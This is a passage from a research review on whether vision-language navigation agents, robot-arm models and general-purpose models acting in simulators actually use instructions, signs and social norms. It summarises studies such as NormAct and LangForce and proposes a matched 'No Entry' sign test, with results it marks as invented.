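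HAMT responded much more strongly to directions than to object names. "Turn left and walk forward" raised the probability of the exits on the left by 38 percentage points, and the equivalent sentence for the right raised the probability of the exits on the right by 44. Naming an object raised the probability of the exits towards it by 6.9 points. A simple rule that favours exits close to straight ahead made errors of a similar size, so HAMT may go forward when it cannot identify the named object. About a third of the moves in its training routes turn by less than 15 degrees, which would encourage this habit.

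Even the 6.9 points may overstate HAMT's response to the object. Adding the sentence raised the average probability HAMT gave the exits towards the object from about 5% to 12.0%. It also cut the probability of stopping from 65% to 37%, so the probability of moving anywhere rose from 35% to 63%. As a share of all movement, the exits towards the object rose only from about 15% to 19%. By this rough calculation, about 4 of the 6.9 points came from the instruction to walk and the rest from the name of the object. A control sentence such as "Walk on" would have separated the two effects directly.

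HAMT performs better overall than EnvDrop but responds only slightly better to objects. Yang and colleagues score each skill by the average probability an agent assigns to the correct moves. On turns, HAMT scored 43.7% and EnvDrop scored 27.1%. On objects, they scored 12.0% and 11.1%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested HAMT and found that hiding the nouns reduced its success by 32%, compared with 23% for the control. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding, because Zhu's nouns include doors and rooms, which Yang and colleagues excluded or tested separately. An agent can also use nouns to decide when to stop ("stop by the table"), and small effects on single moves add up over a route.

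Many of the 839 cases come from the same buildings, and some share a route, so they are not independent. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect with a statistical model that lets both the baseline and the response to the sentence vary by building and route. Under this model, HAMT's response to objects is weak but still clearly above zero. A test of signs at several junctions in one city would need a similar correction, because neighbouring junctions share buildings, lighting and camera positions.

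Yang and colleagues' method shows how much a phrase changes a decision, but not why a change is small. HAMT may not have detected the chair, may not have linked it to the word "chair", or may have followed its tendency to go forward. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the image as well, for example by making the chair larger.

### Explorers that search by geometry alone

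In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), researchers have examined how well an agent can find objects without reasoning about where they are likely to be. Such an agent keeps a map of the floor in which each cell is free, occupied or unknown. A frontier is the border between free and unknown cells. The agent goes to one frontier after another and so sees the whole building, coming across the object on the way.

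*When Engineering Outruns Intelligence* (Aghaei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such an explorer to re-examine *InstructNav* (2024), a language-guided system that needs no navigation training. InstructNav prompts GPT-4 with a list of detected objects to get a suggestion for where to go next. It also sends a panorama to GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images, which picks the most promising of 12 compass directions. It then converts both answers into scores on a map, and its planner directs the agent to the cell with the highest total.

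Aghaei and colleagues replaced this guidance with a score based on distance to the frontier. In the paper's first version, the score for a navigable cell $x$ and a frontier $f$ is

$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{d(x, f)}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d(x,f)$ is the distance from the cell to the nearest point of the frontier, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance on the current map. Cells close to a frontier score near 1.

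The latest version of the paper compares the systems while controlling for the object detector. The geometric explorer, now called the Frontier Proximity Explorer, matches or exceeds InstructNav on HM3D and MP3D, two collections of scanned buildings. It also runs faster and makes no calls to a language model. A variant in which a language model votes on the frontiers is about as accurate. Aghaei and colleagues conclude that well-engineered frontier geometry accounts for much of the progress that others had credited to language models.

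The first version reported a larger advantage, but its comparison was less fair. Aghaei and colleagues' explorer succeeded in 61.1% of 2,000 HM3D episodes, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 36.0%, while InstructNav's published figures were 58.0% and 20.9%. InstructNav relied on a detector that sometimes labelled almost the whole image "magazine", and the researchers had removed this detector from their own agents. The variant with language-model votes received the simulator's true object labels instead. The explorer probably did too, since it also had to recognise its goal, so part of its advantage may have come from better recognition. The benefit of the votes is also uncertain, because they raised success from 57.5% to 59.5% on a subset of 200 episodes, a difference of only four episodes.

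Once the goal comes into view, the explorer needs a semantic cue as well as geometry, because it has to identify the object and go to it. The result concerns only the search before that point.

The results in *BioVLN* (2026) appear to favor geometry even more strongly, although most of its simulated biomedical laboratories are single 8 by 6 m rooms, which gave a language model little to reason about. An explorer that always went to the nearest frontier found the requested instrument in 74.4% to 87.5% of episodes. An agent that followed the precomputed shortest path succeeded in only 71.9% to 80.0%, because its coarse steps and turns could not always bring it close enough to the goal. Asking a language model to choose between equally distant frontiers made no difference on four of the five test sets.

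The explorer's path lengths cast doubt on this result. On all four test sets for which *BioVLN* gives an SPL, the explorer's SPL equals its success rate. SPL discounts detours, so the explorer's successful routes must all have been about as short as possible, which would be very unlikely if it had to search for the instrument. The software may have given the explorer the goal's position, in which case its success would be weak evidence of how well an agent can search without semantics.

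The newer ObjectNav system in *Frontier-as-Token* (Shi and Ding, 2026) uses semantic information to choose where to search. It gives a vision-language model (VLM) the camera image, a map with numbered frontiers, and a table of each frontier's geometric and semantic features. The VLM compares the frontiers before choosing one. When the VLM's confidence is low, the system falls back on a formula that adds each frontier's average semantic score to a bonus for frontiers it has seldom chosen. The system succeeds in 63.2% of episodes on HM3D's first version, with an SPL of 34.8%.

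These figures are close to the 61.1% and 36.0% that Aghaei and colleagues first reported for their geometric explorer on the same benchmark. One agent can therefore use semantic information to search while another does almost as well without it. The geometric explorer's success shows that the benchmark does not require semantic search, but not that any particular agent ignores semantic cues. To find out which cues an agent uses, researchers have to change the cues it receives.

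### A matched test for signs

The proposed test below combines the controls from the masking studies with Yang and colleagues' practice of keeping the route fixed and measuring one decision. It is not an existing benchmark.

The experimenter chooses a junction where the instruction leads into an open street and the agent could take at least one other street. The software moves the agent to the junction along a fixed route and records how often the agent enters the instructed street, or the probability it gives to that move. It does this for four versions of the scene: no sign, a blank board, a "No Entry" sign of normal size and an enlarged "No Entry" sign. If the sign would be visible from earlier points on the route, the experimenter has to change those images too, or the sign will suddenly appear when the agent reaches the junction.

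Separately, the experimenter shows the model the same images at the same resolution and asks which streets a driver may enter. This question doesn't mention a sign, so it gives the model less help than "What does this sign mean?" would. Asking the same question about the scene without a sign shows how often the model wrongly calls a street closed.

If $p$ is the rate at which the agent enters the street, the cue effect is the fall in that rate when the sign is added:

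$$p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{sign}} = (p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{blank}}) + (p_{\text{blank}} - p_{\text{sign}})$$

The first bracket measures the agent's reaction to any new object, including traces of image editing. The second measures its reaction to what is on the board. The table shows invented results, in entries per 100 runs, for five types of agent behavior.

| Agent | No sign | Blank board | Sign | Enlarged sign | Says the street is closed (normal sign) | Says the street is closed (enlarged sign) |
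|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see the sign | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Sees it but does not understand it | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | No | No |
| Understands it but does not act on it | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Obeys the sign | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids any board | 90 | 40 | 40 | 20 | Either | Either |

Comparing how often the agent enters with the normal sign and with the enlarged one shows whether the normal sign was too small for it to see. If the agent enters just as often either way, its answers about the enlarged sign show whether it failed to understand the sign or understood it but did not act on it. If an agent can only output moves, the test can identify a sign that was too small but cannot separate the other two explanations. Questioning the VLM on which such an agent was built would not separate them either, because navigation training may have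 changed how the model uses its learned information.

A model may answer wrongly about the enlarged sign because it doesn't know the rule or because it doesn't recognise the symbol in the image. Asking the question in words alone ("What does a red disc with a white bar mean on a road?") can show whether it knows the rule. In *BioVLN*, for example, GPT-4o could identify every laboratory instrument from text but only 13.3% of them from rendered images, and it called a refrigerator with almost no surface detail a "gray rectangle".

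An enlarged sign covers more of the street and may look like an obstacle, so the experimenter should also show a blank board of the same size. Because the blank board lacks the real sign's red, the test also needs the harmless red sign suggested for the running example to check whether the agent avoids anything red.

Two agents with very different violation rates can respond equally weakly to a sign. Suppose each agent faces the junction 100 times without the sign and 100 times with it.

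| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Enters without the sign | 90 | 40 |
| Enters with the sign | 85 | 35 |
| Violation rate | 85% | 35% |
| Cue effect | 5 points | 5 points |

Agent B usually avoids the street even when it is open to traffic, perhaps because it follows instructions badly, and the sign changes its behaviour no more than Agent A's. A score that counts only violations, such as Rule-VLN's constraint violation rate (CVR), would still make Agent B look much safer than Agent A. If engineers improved Agent B's route-following without changing its response to signs, it would commit more violations.

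The cue effect cannot exceed the entry rate without the sign. If both agents obeyed every sign, Agent A would have a cue effect of 90 points and Agent B only 40. The experimenter should therefore report both entry rates and choose junctions that the agents nearly always enter without a sign.

A difference of five points is also too small to distinguish from chance after 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the cue effect is about −4 to 14 points for Agent A and −8 to 18 for Agent B. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the experimenter would need about 680 runs per condition for Agent A and 1,470 for Agent B.

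Testing 100 different junctions, each with and without the sign, is more efficient because every junction serves as its own control. Suppose the sign stops Agent A from entering five junctions it would otherwise have entered and has no effect at the other 95. If the sign did nothing and the changes were random, all five would go the same way one time in 16, so this result is only weak evidence that the sign has an effect. Recording probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did, would also reveal changes too small to alter the agent's chosen move.

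Wen and colleagues already have half the images for such a test, since every scene with a painted sign has an original without one. Their image generator could presumably add blank boards and larger signs at the same places.

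## The same conflict in robot arms

Experiments on robot arms test models related to navigation agents, but they don't test navigation itself. The arms run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which, like many navigation agents, start from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM).

Researchers can more easily find out why a model chose wrongly when it controls a robot arm. They can swap two objects on a table, or ask for a different one, and the correct response is still a grasp that the arm has practised many times. A street agent that obeys a "No Entry" sign, by contrast, must also find a detour. In most of the arm experiments, though, the scene suggests a familiar task and the model neglects the instruction. At the junction, the instruction ("take the first left") leads into the forbidden street, and the model neglects the sign, which is a small part of the image.

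### Success without an instruction

*LangForce* tested whether a robot arm needs its instructions by training one copy of a VLA normally and another on images alone. On 24 tabletop tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, the copy that never received an instruction succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the normal one.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in four groups. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on LIBERO. They used models trained with instructions, including $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence, and withheld the instruction only at test time. Each cell in the table gives success with the instruction, then without it.

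| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce's base model (separate copy trained without instructions) | 97.8% / 90.2% | 98.8% / 99.6% | 92.0% / 86.0% | 97.4% / 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% / 83.2% | 98.4% / 98.2% | 94.5% / 85.0% | 97.9% / 10.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.8% / 68.2% | 98.2% / 56.6% | 92.4% / 71.6% | 98.0% / 10.2% |
| $\pi_0$ | 96.8% / 28.0% | 98.8% / 26.8% | 85.2% / 15.6% | 95.8% / 3.4% |

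All tasks in the Goal group share one scene, so the image does not reveal which task to do. In the other groups, the scene usually identifies the task, and the instruction adds little information beyond it. The first row shows that a model can do well without instructions, but not that the normally trained copy ignores them. The other rows are more direct evidence, and their results differ a lot. With an empty instruction, $\pi_0$ lost most of its success in every group, either because it relied on the instruction or because an empty one was unfamiliar input.

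A policy that works from images alone may also fail in new surroundings. On recordings of real robots, LangForce's image-only copy reached a training loss of 0.13, not far from the normal model's 0.08. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from those recordings, the image-only copy succeeded in almost no trials, while the normal model succeeded in 55.2%.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, call the underlying property of the data "low scene entropy". Scene entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the task remains once the starting scene is known. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, it equals

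$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks that share scene $s$ and $K$ is the total number of tasks. A scene with only one task adds nothing. LIBERO's four groups together have a scene entropy of 0.880 bits, and by this formula the Goal group, with ten tasks in one scene, accounts for about 0.83 of them.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, that gives models new but feasible instructions in the scenes they trained on. Its "grounding rate" is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the arm completes the task. $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9% it completed the scene's training task instead. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 4.7% of trials and completed the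 training task in 78.6%.

To test whether the familiar object was drawing the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it from 15 of these tasks and kept the instructions the same. Average grounding across three models rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models could therefore carry out many of the new instructions but did something else when the familiar object was present. Part of the gain may have come from the less crowded scene, which left fewer things to touch by mistake and more room for the gripper. Removing an unrelated object instead would have measured that effect.

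The same behavior appeared on a real robot arm. The model controlling it, $\pi_{0.5}$, was trained on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the other two. When told to pick up the left or right cup, the arm took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. In another task, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it often added the banana.

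### A word that triggers a movement

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a condition called "kinematic isolation", in which the arm has already practised every movement the test requires. In a coffee-making task, the arm had to grasp one of two objects. Some instructions named a position ("top" or "bottom") and others a colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" went with a downward movement, but at test time the red object was at the top. The table shows how often each model chose the correct object. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

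| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 model responded to the colour words but had learned the wrong meaning for them. A model that ignored the instruction and always took the upper object would have scored 100% on "red" and 0% on "blue". GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on both, so it almost always went to the position paired with that word in training. The study calls this a "lexical-kinematic shortcut", a link from a word to a movement that bypasses the image.

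Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction, which the study calls a "visual-layout bias". It did well on "red" because the red object was now at the top. $\pi_{0.5}$ often stopped early, possibly because the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 trials per cell. With so few trials, none of $\pi_{0.5}$'s scores differs clearly from chance.

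During fine-tuning, the researchers froze the vision encoder and language model in GR00T-N1.6's VLM and trained only the parts that connect them to the movements. The model's error therefore did not come from the VLM losing its knowledge of colours. The trained parts could learn to treat "red" as "down" while that knowledge stayed intact.

They also tested how much accuracy a VLM loses with the small images that many arms use. A two-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 scored 29.5% at locating described places in detailed images, but only 7.5% when it received a single image 224 pixels wide. The test used a different model and no arm, so it cannot explain GR00T-N1.6's result, but a similar loss of detail could make a navigation agent miss a small sign.

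### When the instruction is the shortcut

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some models follow the instruction closely and still go to the wrong place. They asked six models to fetch objects that the models had learned to fetch in other scenes. They then recorded whether the gripper first closed at the location of the scene's usual target, at the requested object's location in training, or on the requested object itself.

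| Model | Trials | Scene's usual target | Requested object's place in training | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene. The $\pi$ family followed the instruction but went to a remembered place instead of the object. Zhang and colleagues call this an "instruction shortcut", and it resembles GR00T-N1.6's response to "red".

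This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly returned to the scene's usual task. The different tests may explain this. Many of Fang and colleagues' instructions named objects that were only in the background during training, or absent from it, so $\pi_{0.5}$ had not learned where to reach for them. In LIBERO's Object group, training targets also stand in one of only two places, so an arm that goes to the requested object's usual place can reach the scene's usual target and appear to have ignored the instruction. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the requested object's usual place differed from that of the scene's usual target.

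The dominant cue also depends on the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on two LIBERO tasks, each shown from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. $\pi_0$, which had followed the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' test, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of the swapped trials. SmolVLA, which had mostly followed the scene in Zhang and colleagues' test, never followed the camera angle, but it completed only 10% of the tasks with swapped angles. When its VLM was replaced with an older version, SmolVLA followed the angle in 45% of trials, so the pretrained model matters too.

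### An object located but not reached

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether $\pi_{0.5}$ could locate the requested object. They swapped the positions of that object and another one, and kept the instruction unchanged. $\pi_{0.5}$ usually reached for the old position, but attention from the object's name shifted to the new one, where it was on average 6.4 times as strong as across the whole image. For $\pi_0$, attention to the new position was slightly below the image average.

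In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. It can reach the parts of the network that process the image, which then pass on the named object's location, or it can directly reach the parts that produce the movement. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects. They excluded grasps at places where another task's target had stood in training, because the model could have been repeating a remembered location.

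With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, the arm still reached 199 of 200 with the direct route blocked. The object's location therefore influenced the movement, but the instruction's direct link to the old place usually outweighed it.

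This result is closest to "did not act on it" among the three explanations for passing a sign. But the same wrong movement can have other causes. When the named object was a bottle of barbecue sauce, $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention showed little preference for it, so the model may not have connected the name with the bottle.

### Training in ambiguous scenes

*LangForce* recommends collecting more data in scenes that allow several tasks, so that a model has to use the instruction. Guo and colleagues put 75 training tasks into six scenes, which gave a scene entropy of 3.782 bits. They fine-tuned nine models on 3,750 demonstrations, then swapped objects, recombined familiar words into new instructions, or did both. Their "intent score" measures whether the arm attempts the correct action, even if it then drops the object.

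| Model and type of instruction | Familiar test | Objects swapped | Words recombined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| $\pi_0$, spatial relations | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, object properties | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| $\pi_0$, object properties | 95.6% | 77.5% | 36.3% | 35.2% |

The ambiguous scenes did make the instruction necessary. Without it, $\pi_{0.5}$'s score on the familiar spatial test fell from 99.1% to 16.0%. But Guo and colleagues conclude that the models used each instruction mainly as a label for a learned task, without linking its words to what they referred to.

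Adding more of the same training data barely helped. For object properties, the gap in scores between the familiar test and the test with recombined words stayed at about 55 points when the demonstrations per task doubled from 25 to 50. Training on five phrasings of each instruction instead of one improved scores on two of the three harder tests. Guo and colleagues did not try adding new layouts to the training data, which might have helped more.

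A better VLM did not solve the problem either. The VLM inside the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ correctly answered only 3 of 20 questions about objects, colours and positions, and the arm still acted wrongly in about half of the episodes that the correct answers covered. Qwen3-VL, a stronger VLM, answered 19 correctly, but an arm built on it scored 67.9% on the familiar test and only 6.3% after the objects were swapped. Qwen3-VL gave those answers before robot training, so the finished arm may have lost some of that ability. Training it on questions and movements together should have prevented this loss, but it did not raise the arm's score on swapped objects.

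### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), compares two predictions at each step, one made with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Here $a$ is a predicted movement and $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\omega = 1$, the arm moves as usual. Suppose it would move 10 cm right, towards the familiar object, without an instruction, and 4 cm right with one. At $\omega = 1.5$, it moves $10 + 1.5 \times (4 - 10) = 1$ cm right.

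On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s grounding from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success from 13.2% to 16.8%. When a separate model trained on images alone supplied $a_{\text{without}}$, grounding reached 46.3% and success 21.7%. This version almost doubled memory use, and both versions raised the time per prediction from 80 milliseconds to around 130.

Other groups found larger drops in performance. When Zhang and colleagues applied CAG to $\pi_{0.5}$, success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. CAG can also strengthen the link to a remembered place. The arm reached a moved can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without CAG but only 5 with it, when it mostly grasped the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. Guo and colleagues tried a closely related method in their ambiguous scenes, and the intent score on familiar tasks fell from 93.6% to 43.6% at a strength of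 1.5. They suggest that many tasks are possible when the model has no instruction, so the difference between its predictions with and without one is mostly noise.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), measures how the predicted movement changes when each route is blocked, then amplifies the effect of the route through the image and subtracts the effect of the direct one. In LIBERO's Object group with moved objects, PSG raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen PSG's settings on some of the same tasks, but success also doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%, in episodes that shared no task or starting position with those used to choose the settings. On the original tasks, success fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Each prediction took about 50% longer with PSG.

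PSG can only amplify an influence that already exists. It gave no gain on the barbecue sauce, and $\pi_0$ still made almost no correct reaches with it.

In a street agent, amplifying the instruction "take the first left" would push the agent into the forbidden street. A version for signs would have to compare predictions with and without the sign in the image, as the matched test does. It would need to locate the sign first, and it would have no effect if the two predictions were the same.

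### Changing the training

The LangForce method adds a training objective and 64 learned tokens, which collect the information needed for a movement. In one training pass, these tokens come before the instruction and have access only to the image, while in a second pass they come after it and have access to both. The added objective rewards the model when the tokens from the image-only pass make the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. This pushes the tokens to represent movements that match particular instructions. After training, the arm runs only the second pass, so it is no slower in use.

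Success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of the SimplerEnv gain. A real arm picked up blocks of an unfamiliar colour in 9 of 30 trials, up from 2.

In Guo and colleagues' test of object properties, LangForce did no better than the same kind of model without it. Both scored 6.3% after the objects were swapped, and with recombined words LangForce scored 18.6% while the model without it scored 31.1%. Guo and colleagues argue that LangForce's objective strengthens the statistical link between words and movements without teaching the model what the words refer to. For example, linking "red" to "down" would also satisfy the objective.

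Gerigk and colleagues instead make misleading visual cues harder to use, with a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier predicts the task from the image features, while training also adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. The finished model's image features still contain information about the task, but the instruction becomes the more dependable cue because the features keep shifting during training.

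With exchanged camera angles, $\pi_0$ followed the angle 99% of the time before scrubbing and 0% after, and its success rose from 0% to 48%. Its success with the familiar angles barely changed. For $\pi_{0.5}$, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs, and success with the familiar angles fell from 66% to 45%. On a real arm, scrubbing raised the success of a SmolVLA variant that had always followed the cup's colour and the background from 0% to 100%, but there was only one training run per condition. Gerigk and colleagues tuned the scrubbing strength for each model partly on its success with exchanged cues, so the gains may be smaller where engineers cannot test for the shortcut in advance.

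Scrubbing could harm a street agent. If the classifier were trained to predict the demonstrated turn, a "No Entry" sign that had changed that turn would be one of the most useful features in the image, so scrubbing would make it harder for the agent to rely on the sign.

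## Whether models that recognise a rule obey it

Engineers had fine-tuned the robot arms' models on demonstrations, and that training can make a model fail to use what it learned earlier. General-purpose models such as GPT-6, which plans a robot's moves in Navigent, are used without this fine-tuning and can explain what a "No Entry" sign means. Testing them can therefore show whether recognising a rule is enough for a model to obey it without a reminder. Three studies from 2026 found that general-purpose models often break rules when they act, but the failures have different causes, and many are unrelated to an open path.

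### Norms that the errand does not mention

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on everyday errands in a simulator. Their developers have since released newer models. The agent can finish every errand with or without breaking a social norm. In one errand, it has to reach a bin across the road, with a crosswalk in view. In another, it has to collect a toy from a pickup point where people are queuing. There are 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven kinds of errand.

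The model receives the errand, a first-person image, a copy of that image with the objects numbered, and a list of the objects in view. It replies with a sequence of actions such as "move to object", "knock on door" or "speak to". The simulator carries them out and returns a new image, and this exchange runs for up to three rounds. Zhao and colleagues then score separately whether the agent finished the errand and whether it obeyed the norm.

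Many earlier benchmarks test models with direct questions about whether a behaviour is appropriate. NormAct instead gives each model an errand in every scene and runs the scene three times, changing only the errand's wording. The first version gives the errand alone ("Please go to the trash bin across the road"). The second adds a general reminder ("Please follow traffic rules"), and the third states the rule itself, which here is to use the crosswalk. A model that obeys only in the third version was able to behave correctly but did not apply the norm on its own.

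Without a reminder, the models finished 67.4% of the errands but obeyed the norm in 24.7% of the runs. They broke the norm in about seven in ten of the errands they finished. Each table cell gives the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the norm, then the share in which it also finished the errand.

| Errand | No reminder | General reminder | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7% / 0.7% | 16.7% / 6.0% | 71.3% / 47.3% |
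| Crossing a road | 37.3% / 27.3% | 42.7% / 24.7% | 38.7% / 29.3% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% / 9.3% | 35.3% / 35.3% | 32.0% / 32.0% |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% / 56.0% | 74.0% / 54.0% | 92.7% / 42.7% |
| Putting a mop back after use | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.7% / 10.7% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| Washing a used bowl | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 42.7% / 36.7% |
| All eleven kinds | 24.7% / 20.3% | 43.9% / 34.5% | 63.8% / 50.6% |

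The second number in each cell matters because an agent can obey some norms by doing nothing. When the prompt told the models not to interrupt people in conversation, compliance rose to 92.7%, but in half of all runs the agent obeyed the rule and never got the directions it needed. In those runs, the agent resembles the one that halts at the "No Entry" sign and never reaches its goal.

The mop and bowl cases show that a model can neglect a norm even when no open path leads it astray. No model washed the bowl unless the prompt stated the rule. But these are omissions, and a model may treat the errand as complete once it has eaten the bread, whereas a prohibition such as "No Entry" applies while the agent is still on its way.

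### The open bedroom door

The private-room errand most resembles the junction in the running example. A friend asks the agent to help find a ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The agent can finish the errand from outside by telling the friend where the ball is. To obey the norm, it must not enter the bedroom or pick anything up. The doorway is an obvious geometric cue to enter, and the only evidence against entering is the kind of room.

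Without a reminder, the three models obeyed in one of 150 runs. When the prompt told them not to enter someone else's bedroom without permission, they obeyed in 107. The door was open in both versions, yet most runs complied once the prompt gave the rule. This suggests that without the reminder, the models never connected the bedroom with a restriction on their route, rather than knowing the room was off limits and entering because the doorway was too attractive. Of the three explanations for passing a sign, this fits "did not understand it".

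The norm itself is debatable. The friend asked for help finding the ball, and a human guest might reasonably take this as permission to look in the bedroom. Stating the rule removes this ambiguity as well as reminding the model about privacy, so part of the rise from 0.7% to 71.3% may reflect a change in what the model had permission to do. A "No Entry" sign is less ambiguous about permission.

### Putting the scene into words

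To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. The first was a sentence describing the relevant facts, such as that a marked crossing is visible on the road. The second was five general rules that software retrieved from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 social norms. The third was a short description of the scene and the norm that applied, which a small vision-language model called NormPredictor generated from the image.

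| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Finished the errand | Obeyed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved rules | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's description | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Stated rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

A description of the facts helped almost as much as the rule itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has enough general knowledge of norms and its main difficulty is identifying which parts of the scene matter. By this account, many of the violations are failures to see or understand, and better recognition should prevent them.

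However, some of the descriptions do more than report facts. The one for the private-room errand tells the model to consider whether it should enter even though the door is open, which is close to reminding it of the norm. The weak result for retrieved rules is also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the five rules fitted the scene. If the software retrieved irrelevant rules, they would not have helped the model, however well it used its knowledge.

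NormPredictor's results suggest that naming the norm is not enough. For private rooms, it identified the right norm in 94% of the scenes, but Gemini 3 Pro both obeyed the norm and finished the errand in only 16%. For respect of other people's belongings, NormPredictor was right in only 40% of the scenes, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 64%. Across the eleven kinds of errand, the correlation between NormPredictor's accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate is only about 0.2. In some of the private-room failures, the agent may have stayed outside but never reported where the ball was, so the low success rate may not be due to disobedience alone.

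*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research fellowship at Anthropic, also compares words with images. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but did much worse with the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

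Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' frequent failure to understand their surroundings. A written scenario states that there is a toddler and that the object is a knife, whereas a model controlling a robot must infer this from what it observes. This fits NormAct's finding that a description in words restores much of the lost compliance. The knife result supports "did not see it" or "did not understand it" as explanations. Because it concerns the identity of an object and a person, it can be explained without an open path.

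Both studies therefore strengthen the case for questioning a model about a sign with the images the agent sees, not in words alone.

### Rules that models break after being told

When the prompt stated the norm, agents in NormAct still broke it in 36.2% of runs, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain these failures. The clearest example is the road crossing, where stating the rule raised compliance from 37.3% to 38.7%, or by two runs out of 150. The crosswalk was visible in every scene, and Zhao and colleagues had checked that the agent could cross it using the available actions.

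Some of the failures could come from poor route planning, though the models may also have understood the rule and disregarded it. The main action for walking takes an object as its target and leaves the exact path to the simulator, so a model that selects the bin may end up on the open roadway without having chosen that route. To use the crosswalk, it must first pick an intermediate target there and then continue to the bin. Failures caused by poor planning would not show that the models gave the open road more weight than the rule.

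Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini assign a cause to each failed run. Failures attributed to not recognising the relevant norm made up 47.3% of all runs without a reminder and 12.5% when the prompt stated the rule. Those attributed to a conflict between the norm and the errand rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. This suggests that more of the remaining failures occur after the navigation model has recognised the rule.

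These labels are only a rough guide. "Conflict" covers both agents that broke the rule to finish the errand and agents that obeyed the rule and failed the errand, and only the first group resembles driving past a sign. One of the researchers reviewed 120 labels and agreed with 81%, but could see GPT-4o-mini's answer while deciding.

### Restrictions on a city route

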